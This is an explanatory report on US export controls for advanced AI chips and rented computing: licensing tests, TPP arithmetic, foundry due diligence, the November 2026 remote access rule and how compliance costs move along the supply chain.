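# Who bears the burden of AI compute export controls and anti-distillation rules: developers, infrastructure providers or deployers

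## The companies in the chain and the two kinds of rule

US export controls on AI computing restrict who may obtain advanced AI chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large amounts of computing on them in data centres abroad. The United States is also building a response to unauthorised distillation. Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, and it is unauthorised when it breaks the terms or access limits of the company that owns the copied model. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs needs less computing of its own, so distillation can replace some of the computing that chip controls deny.

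Chinese AI companies are the main target of both kinds of rule, but the rules work largely through the companies that design, make, ship, house, rent out, resell and use the technology, because officials in Washington can reach those companies more easily.

### One service, from chip to desk

Suppose an insurance company in Oslo has its claims staff use an AI model to summarise medical reports. Such an insurer would rely on an ordinary chain of companies.

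The chain starts with a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD, which sells processors but does not manufacture them. A foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Packaging and testing firms mount the silicon together with fast memory, and a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds the packaged chips into machines. A data centre operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling. It sometimes owns the servers too, and sometimes houses servers that belong to a tenant. A cloud provider then rents out time on the servers.

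The chain so far has involved physical goods, but the remaining companies buy or sell services delivered over a network. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, uses servers it owns or rents to train a model and then run it for customers. A reseller offers that model to businesses under its own contract and invoice. It may be a cloud company with a catalogue of models, or a software firm that has built the model into a product for handling claims. The insurer sends text and gets text back, and probably doesn't know which country the chips are in.

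This report uses three labels for companies in the part of the chain where computing becomes a service. A model developer trains AI models and sells or publishes them. An infrastructure provider owns or operates data centres or rents out computing power, as a cloud seller does. An enterprise deployer, like the insurer, uses someone else's model in its own work or products.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models, resells other developers' models through its cloud business and puts AI into its own products. In other cases, one firm owns the building, another owns the servers and a third rents out time on them, which makes it much less obvious who has to ask for permission when a new customer arrives.

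### How an export control works

The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its newest texts use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, as US official texts have done since Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). However, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still use "AI".

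The starting point of the EAR is permissive. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which sets out the general prohibitions, anyone may go ahead with a transaction without a licence unless the regulations state a requirement for one. Whether they do depends on five kinds of fact:

- what the item is
- which country it is going to
- who will end up with it
- what that user will do with it
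- what else the parties do in support of certain weapons or military-intelligence projects, such as financing them or forwarding freight

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. A licence exception is a standing permission that a company can use without applying if it meets the conditions.

A server full of advanced AI chips is classified as sensitive on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of controlled items. That classification alone means it needs a licence to go to China. The same server can go to Norway without a licence as far as the destination is concerned, but it needs one if the buyer is a subsidiary of a Beijing company. Since November 2026, a sale to a Norwegian-owned buyer can also require a licence if the buyer plans to rent most of the server's capacity to a developer in Beijing and that capacity is large enough. This is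 an end-use control, meaning a requirement that depends on what someone will do with the item. Any one of these checks can trigger a licence requirement, so a seller has to look at the user and the planned use as well as the country.

"Export" here means sending an item out of the United States. The EAR also cover reexport, from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, to a new user or a new use within a foreign country. The general prohibitions extend to certain foreign-made "direct products" of US technology or software, so a US regulation can govern a chip made by a Taiwanese foundry even if the chip never enters the United States.

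The duty to get a licence binds whoever makes the transfer. For an export, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. This is normally the seller, not the airline. The duty still applies once the chips are overseas. A distributor in Singapore that sells servers on to a customer in Indonesia is making a reexport and must work through the same licensing questions itself, whatever the original seller concluded.

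A company can violate export controls even if someone else arranged the shipment. The tenth and last general prohibition forbids selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A bank that lends against a shipment of servers it knows to be illegal can therefore be in violation itself.

Remote access fits this scheme badly. A developer in Shanghai that logs in to servers in Oslo receives no chip, so on the traditional reading nobody has exported anything to Shanghai. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that reading to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing cloud computing capacity falls outside the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. The November 2026 remote access rule narrows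 it by regulating both the supply of chips to the data centre and later changes in how the data centre uses them.

### What a company has to know

Civil liability under the export control statute generally requires no intent. FedEx challenged the Commerce Department's claim that it could hold the carrier strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for aiding and abetting other people's violations. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the department, relying on the text of the statute, its own precedents and deference to the executive on national security. So a carrier that ships a parcel in good faith can still owe a civil penalty if the shipment violates the controls. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* reserves criminal liability for people who act "willfully" (roughly, aware that what they are doing is unlawful), and individuals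 then risk prison.

Some prohibitions require a particular state of mind, without which there is no violation, civil or criminal. One that matters a good deal for AI chips is the general prohibition on supplying forbidden users and uses, which applies to a person who does so "knowingly". A seller that ships controlled chips to Shanghai without a licence is liable whatever it believed, but a seller that ships them to the Norwegian data centre is liable over the data centre's Beijing customer only if it had knowledge of that customer when it shipped.

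The EAR's definition of "knowledge", however, is broader than the ordinary one. The BIS glossary includes both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. For example, a distributor might receive a very large order from a company founded four months earlier, with no website and no data centre anyone can find. If the distributor fills the order without asking questions, it can't rely on ignorance as a defence. The definition pushes sellers to check who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do, because skipping these checks can itself become evidence of knowledge.

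### Headquarters, parents and lists

Much of the checking concerns whether a customer counts as Chinese, and the EAR have more than one way of deciding.

Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* gives Afghanistan, China, Iraq, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela as examples. The chip rules usually add Macau, which is not in the group, and "China" here includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

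The State Department decides which countries are under embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its own table, but a note in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* gives the State Department's list priority where the two differ. For example, the State Department published its removal of Cambodia on 7 November 2025, but BIS did not amend its table to match until 3 February 2026.

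The chip rules depend on the location of a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, as well as the company's own location. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporting advanced computing items to a company requires a licence if that company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even when the company receiving the items is located elsewhere. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023.

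The test depends on where a company is headquartered, so a minority shareholder in Shanghai does not by itself make a Norwegian company Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, still requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers from those places. This could be slow when a customer is owned through several layers of holding companies.

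The Entity List names foreign persons and organisations to whom US exporters may send specified items only with a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often presumes it will refuse, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025). A committee chaired by BIS maintains the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign affiliates in which listed companies own at least half, then suspended the extension that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, ownership alone does not put a subsidiary under its parent's listing. Exporters may still need a licence to send that subsidiary advanced chips, because the headquarters test applies separately.

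### Where a duty comes from

When a company says that it "has to" check its customers or block certain uses, the obligation may have any of four sources.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order in force, and a company that breaks it can face government penalties. An interim final rule is as binding as any other, even while the agency is still taking comments. The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. A published rule is not always enforced, however. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that between the announcement and the rescission, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied.

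A bill that Congress has not enacted does not bind any company, though a company may be wise to prepare for it.

A model developer's terms of service are a contract with its customers. If the terms forbid customers to train competing models on the developer's outputs, the developer can close the account of a customer that does so, or sue for breach. The breach alone is not an offence against the state, and someone who never accepted the terms generally owes nothing under them.

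Voluntary practice is whatever a company does without a legal or contractual obligation. A developer that voluntarily monitors its traffic for signs of copying, for example, can stop at any time without having to explain why.

A practice can move from one of these categories to another. For example, under the January 2026 rule on licences for chips to China (Federal Register, 2026), a company applying for a licence has to show that the buyer abroad will use rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A qualified outside laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The rule therefore creates work for at least the buyer and the laboratory, as well as the applicant. Customer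 checks that the buyer might once have run under its own policy become a condition of the applicant's licence, so the applicant has good reason to write them into the sales contract.

### Who is bound and who pays

The party that a rule binds need not be the party that bears its burden. Economists make the same distinction for taxes. A government may collect a fuel tax from refineries while drivers pay most of it at the pump. The burdens of chip and distillation rules include staff time on ownership searches, laboratory fees, weeks of waiting for a licence, and customers a company turns away. They fall first on whoever does the compliance work. Whether they stay there depends on the contracts along the chain and on whether customers can go elsewhere.

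The insurer in Oslo exports nothing and applies for no licence, but it could still pay more for each report it summarises if the cloud seller adds the cost of customer checks to its rental rates and the developer and reseller pass the increase along. If the cloud seller has instead signed a three-year contract at a fixed price, it has to absorb the cost itself and the insurer pays nothing extra, even though the legal duty is the same in both cases.

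## Chip designers, foundries and exporters: licences to ship advanced chips

A company that wants to ship an AI chip first has to classify it. Most advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, and servers that contain them fall under related entries such as 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power.

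### How to work out a chip's TPP

The formula comes from the text of the entry that BIS (2025) published in January 2025:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations are most of what the chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

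Nvidia's data sheet for the H200, a data centre chip, advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The EAR count only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 MacTOPS. The TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed and the TPP is the same.

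The entry has two bands for processors, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. They use TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's modern logic circuitry in square millimetres.

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

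The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so its density doesn't matter. Density matters for chips below that threshold because, without a density test, a designer could stay under 4,800 by selling smaller chips and letting the buyer link more of them together. A data centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls in the upper band if its circuitry covers 300 square millimetres, in the lower band at 500, and outside both at 800.

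The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this two-band layout in October 2023, replacing a longer list of criteria. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, fall outside both bands if their TPP is below 4,800, and may qualify for a licence exception if it is higher. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers the fast stacked memory that sits beside AI processors.

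### The exporter's steps

Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order for several hundred H200s from a data centre company. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. It classifies the item. The chip designer's data sheet normally settles this, and the server maker can rely on it unless something looks wrong.

2. It checks the destination. The November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster, and added five more countries. D:1 and D:4 are lists based on national security and missile technology concerns, and between them they take in places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Norway is on none of these lists.

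3. It applies the headquarters test to the buyer and the buyer's ultimate parent.

4. It looks for warning signs and asks what the buyer will do with the servers, including whether it will rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. A form that BIS wrote for chip foundries gives an idea of what counts. It covers whether the customer is a genuine business, whether it appears on the government's combined list of restricted parties, whether a freight forwarder is down as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

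5. If any check triggers a requirement, and no licence exception fits, it applies to BIS through the agency's online system and waits.

6. It files the export declaration, sends BIS whatever reports the licence or exclusion calls for, and keeps its records for five years.

In its January 2026 rule, BIS estimates that the paperwork for a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. That may be a fair estimate for filling in the form, but it can't include much of the work in steps 3 and 4, or the certifications that BIS now requires for a sale to China.

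### Selling to China since January 2026

Before January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to send these chips to China. The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), moved applications for some of the chips to case-by-case review. An exporter still needs a licence for every such sale, and BIS can refuse it.

The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000. According to the rule's summary, the policy applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

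To get case-by-case review, the applicant has to certify or supply all of the following:

- **US sales and specifications.** It tells BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, gives the chip's technical specifications and explains any change to them since launch.
- **US supply.** It shows that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, including models other than the one it is exporting. It also shows that they will not take foundry capacity away from chips for US users.
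- **Volume.** The combined TPP of the chips it exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application.
- **Barred users.** It confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no party on the Entity List or certain other lists is involved in the sale or will get remote access.
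- **The buyer's customer checks.** It obtains a description of the buyer's procedures for keeping those parties off the chips, and sends it to BIS.
- **Remote users.** It supplies the list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and the other named places.
- **Rented computing.** If the buyer rents out computing, the applicant verifies that the buyer will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Nor may the buyer give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained there.
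- **Physical security.** It describes how the buyer protects the site.
- **Testing.** It gives BIS the name and US address of the independent laboratory that will test each shipment.

The laboratory may test a sample of its choosing from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

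Foundries in Taiwan make most of the chips in question, but the new policy applies only to exports from the United States. To qualify, a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States, go through the laboratory to meet the testing condition, and leave again. A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of refusal.

The volume cap limits total shipments of each product to China to half the number shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for US use, total shipments to China could reach 200,000, including any already sent. The allowance stops growing once US customers move on to newer chips, however much demand remains in China. A distributor applying for a licence would also need sales figures that probably only the chip's designer has, so in practice designers have a good deal of control over who can use the policy.

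BIS kept the presumption of refusal for sales to the foreign sites of companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, so an exporter is more likely to get a licence to ship an H200 to such a company in Shanghai than to its data centre in Oslo. A Norwegian company that wants to buy the chip and rent it to the Chinese company gets case-by-case review under the November end-use control. BIS did not explain the difference in the January rule. It may prefer to have chips inside China under inspected conditions, or it may not have reconciled the two policies.

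The January policy still appears to be in force. Neither the summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's account of its changes mentions a repeal.

### Five countries and the exclusion for US companies

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the risk that chips sold there will be diverted to Chinese users. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

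The licence requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports the transaction.

This favours the large US cloud companies. A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft can receive a cluster of servers in Johor while a Malaysian-owned operator waits for a licence for the same machines, even if its customers are Malaysian and it has no Chinese business. Japanese and European cloud companies also need a licence there, even though shipments to their home countries don't. Sellers also have a reason to prefer US buyers, since a report is less work than a licence application and carries no risk of refusal.

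A local operator could respond by leasing its building and power to a US company that owns the chips, instead of buying its own. That would keep some of the business in Malaysia, but the local operator would collect rent while the US company had the customers.

The case for the exclusion is that US authorities can subpoena and fine a company headquartered in the United States and prosecute its managers, which is much harder with a company in Jakarta. But a US-owned data centre in Singapore could rent the chips to a Chinese developer as easily as a Singaporean-owned one could. The November end-use control covers such rentals separately, including those by US companies' foreign data centres.

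The governments of the five countries are also under pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists consequences including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

### Why foundries have to presume the worst

The steps above depend on the seller knowing what the chip can do, but a foundry often doesn't know. It makes the chip from a design file, which its contract may forbid it to analyse. BIS acknowledges that even a foundry allowed to analyse the file can have trouble judging the chip's performance from it. A Chinese company could therefore set up a front company abroad to order an AI processor from a foundry in Taiwan and describe the chip as something harmless.

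In January 2025 BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The same applies to chips with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. The presumption covers a large number of ordinary products, because phone and laptop processors are made with these processes too.

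A company that can't overcome the presumption has to get a licence for the chip wherever an H200 would need one. The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome it.

The first depends on who designed the chip. If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the foundry can accept its data sheet. The original approved list had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Authorised designers had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no Chinese parent, and agreed to let the foundry pass information about them to BIS. Under the 2025 text, after 13 April 2026 a designer has to apply for the approved list to get authorised status, and loses that status 180 days after applying.

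The other two ways out depend on counting transistors. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, it can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging companies can do the packaging and give the same attestation. For chips without high-bandwidth memory the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028.)

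BIS chose transistor counts because a manufacturer can verify them. The quick method is to multiply the chip's area by the most transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. On a process that fits 100 million, a chip of 200 square millimetres can't have more than 20 billion, so it passes. A chip of 400 square millimetres comes out at 40 billion and fails. But designers rarely fill a chip completely, so the manufacturer can then run standard design software on the design file to get a closer estimate, which might bring the chip under the limit.

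Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report listing the product names and quantities of the chips they make for authorised designers, and complete the warning-sign form described earlier for each designer. If a "yes" on the form is unresolved, the foundry must investigate before proceeding. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while there are many designers and packagers. It described the burden as minimal.

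In November 2026 BIS closed the two transistor-counting routes to some designers. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, the closure applies to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly added countries. The only route still open to them is the one based on the designer's own status.

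A start-up with its headquarters in Singapore now has little choice but to apply to join the approved list. It has to disclose its ownership and business relationships, describe its planned chips and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Until it is approved, its foundry needs a licence to send it even a modest chip made with a modern process. There is still a licence exception for chips in production, but for chips in 3A090.a the 2025 text limits it to approved and authorised designers, so it probably won't help the start-up.

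BIS places the legal obligation on the foundry here, but the small designer probably bears more of the burden. TSMC can fill the capacity with another customer's order, whereas the designer may have no other foundry that can make its chip.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The suspended 50 per cent affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones, would overlap with the headquarters test for advanced AI chips, which already catches any subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China. The rule would matter more for joint ventures. If a listed Chinese company and a Norwegian one each own half of a data centre business in Oslo, it isn't clear whether the business has a Chinese ultimate parent, but the affiliates rule would catch it either way. The rule would also catch subsidiaries of listed companies from countries outside Country Group D:5, which the headquarters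 test misses.

When the 50% Affiliates Rule returns depends largely on diplomacy. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the latest extension of the rule's suspension, to 10 January 2027, as part of the truce between the two governments. On the day the extension took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 US entities for another two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), that decision implemented an agreement from the two sides' latest trade talks.

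Exporters therefore have to plan for a rule that could return in January or be postponed again. A careful exporter would collect ownership percentages from customers now, although doing so is currently voluntary. Some of that work overlaps with the ownership checks that the November rule already requires.

### Location verification

Once a chip has shipped, the seller usually has no way of knowing where it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require sellers of advanced chips to provide a way to verify where the chips are.

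One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out Shanghai. The test doesn't distinguish Johor from Singapore, and a slow reply may only mean that the network is congested. If the owner keeps the chip offline, the server gets no reply, which is suspicious but doesn't show where the chip is.

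Chip designers would do most of the engineering, since the chip needs a key that its owner can't copy. Data centre operators would have to keep the chips reachable and explain any failure to respond.

Congress could enact the bill alone or as part of a larger law, such as the annual defence bill, which often carries export control measures. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the 2027 defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The full Senate had not yet voted, and the two chambers would then have to agree on one text. The January 2026 conditions for sales to China do not require location verification, so a designer that offers it does so by choice or under a contract.

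### Industry's objections

The foundry rule drew questions from the start. In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, devoted a separate part of its comments to BIS to the foundry provisions (SIA, 2025). 이 describes a more specific concern in South Korea that the November changes will hurt Samsung's foundry business and the six Korean companies, including Samsung, among the 24 approved packaging companies. Smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the routes BIS has narrowed.

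The packagers have a reasonable grievance, because BIS vetted them, decided it could trust their transistor counts, and has not accused them of getting any wrong. But accurate counts don't solve the problem. According to 이, the change is meant to stop a Chinese-funded front company in Southeast Asia from dividing an AI processor into several chips, each below the limit. Every attestation would be true, and the buyer could still link the chips together. A packager can count transistors, but it isn't well placed to find out who is behind the designer. This supports scrutinising designers more closely, but it is a weaker argument for shutting out every unapproved designer in five countries, since most of those designers presumably have nothing to do with China.

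Companies also had little notice. BIS filed the November rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster described some of the changes as unexpected and foresees major implications for a broad set of industries. Certain shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period. The government usually answers that advance warning of a chip control invites buyers to stockpile, and the export control statute lets BIS skip the normal notice and comment period. Companies can still comment on the rule, but they may most need to persuade the Treasury and the National Security Council. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies.

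Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers check their customers. If enforcement is as weak as this suggests, foundries that do the checks properly spend staff time on them and lose orders to less careful competitors.

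## Cloud and data centre operators: the remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced AI chips could usually rent them from a data centre in another country, because BIS had said in opinions of 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing was not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also did not count a foreign customer's use of a program on a US server as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

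This probably did little harm in 2009, when most foreign customers could have bought the processors used in commercial data centres anyway. It became harder to defend after October 2022, when BIS began to restrict AI chips because of the computing they provide. A developer can train a model just as well on rented chips as on chips it owns.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Each provider would have had to verify a customer's name, address and means of payment, find out who really owned the account, and make its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used its computers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the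 President restrict transactions in a declared emergency, together with two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of those orders in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports on training. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, so cloud providers have no obligations under the proposal.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required buyers, for some shipments, to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside a list of approved countries. Renting the chips to customers elsewhere counted as a transfer. BIS never enforced the requirement.

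On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on rented computing. BIS warned that a chip supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same could apply to chips the cloud provider already had. The statement explained how BIS read its existing controls and added no new ones. BIS does not seem to have withdrawn it, but its reach is limited because a developer that rents chips is unlikely to tell the data centre about a military client.

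Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would extend BIS's authority to remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed, and another in January 2026. The Senate does not appear to have passed the current version, which will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

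BIS therefore had to base the November rule on its existing powers over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to certain data centres, but customers don't need one to log in. BIS also treats a later change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer. Much of the rule's complexity comes from this indirect approach.

### When a supplier needs a licence

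Under section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to "covered customers". These are companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. Most are likely to be Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

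According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers both bands of processors in entry 3A090 and servers under 4A090. It also covers the associated software and technology, and related products that the Commerce Control List classifies elsewhere, for instance because they use encryption. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory.

Foreign-made products normally fall outside the EAR if controlled US components make up only a small part of their value, usually up to 25 per cent. This *de minimis* allowance does not apply here. For example, a Japanese company that builds prefabricated data halls with power equipment, cooling and servers could usually ignore US-origin chips that account for a fifth of a hall's price. But under section 744.24 it needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will provide too much of the computing to covered customers. Chips from Taiwanese foundries also come under the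 EAR, because BIS kept the worldwide direct product rule for advanced computing when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The supplier is liable only if it has knowledge, in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of the transaction. A distributor that sells 2,000 H100s to an operator in Oslo therefore has to ask who will rent them, who owns those customers and how much computing power they will get. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as covering "direct or indirect access", so if the operator rents to a reseller in Singapore, which rents to a developer in Beijing, the developer's use counts. The distributor is not liable if the operator signs up its first Chinese customer a year after the chips ship and the distributor had no reason to expect this.

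Read literally, BIS's description means that a seller needs a licence to ship any advanced chips to a data centre that serves covered customers above the threshold, no matter who will use those chips. If the Oslo operator already rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing developer, a seller would need a licence to deliver ten more to the same data centre for a Norwegian hospital. BIS may not intend this, but the wording gives operators a reason to keep large Chinese customers in a separate facility.

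BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Applicants will probably want to offer the kind of evidence BIS already requires for chip sales to China, such as a description of the operator's customer checks.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The threshold is an "aggregate TPP" of 12,000,000, which is the combined TPP of the chips that provide the computing. The H100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H200, has the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP, 15,832. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the Diffusion Rule's national quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each, which is close to the H100's figure.

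12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to a covered customer without a licence. The limit is lower for newer chips. B200s count for about 36,000 each, so the limit is about 333 chips, or fewer than five racks of 72.

An operator in Japan might rent H100s to the local subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen, with 500 in Osaka and 400 near Tokyo. The Osaka chips add up to 7,916,000 TPP and the Tokyo chips to 6,332,800, so each site is below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, as the rule defines it, the operator has to count them together, and the total of 14,248,800 means it needs a licence. It could avoid that by renting out 143 fewer chips or by running the two sites separately.

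BIS presents the rule as bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments, but a large difference remains. The Shenzhen company can rent 757 H100s from a Japanese operator without a licence, while a seller needs a licence to send even one to the company's own site in Japan, and BIS's default is to refuse it.

The threshold also seems to measure only how much computing a customer can use at once, since TPP is a rate. A customer renting 1,000 H100s for a week would exceed it, but one renting 700 for three years would not, despite getting more than a hundred times as much computing in total.

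That would still let a patient developer train a fairly capable model without anyone needing a licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in its technical report on the V3 model that the final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. A cluster of 757 H100s could supply that in a little over five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and V3 dates from December 2024, so matching the best models of 2026 would take far more computing.

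The threshold is probably an even weaker limit on running models than on training them. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and send some of its users to each. Training a single model that way is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the control, so it may come to see the ability to split users across operators as a gap.

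### Which sites and customers to add together

Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A large cloud company may well run its data centres this way across several countries, because customers want their services to keep working when one building fails. It might therefore have to count most of its network together, while a small company with two independent buildings would count each separately.

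If a developer rents 500 chips from each of two competing operators and connects them with its own software, the combined cluster may meet the description. If neither operator knows about the other, neither would have knowledge that the total exceeds the threshold. But an operator that sees heavy, constant traffic between its site and a competitor's might have trouble claiming that it suspected nothing.

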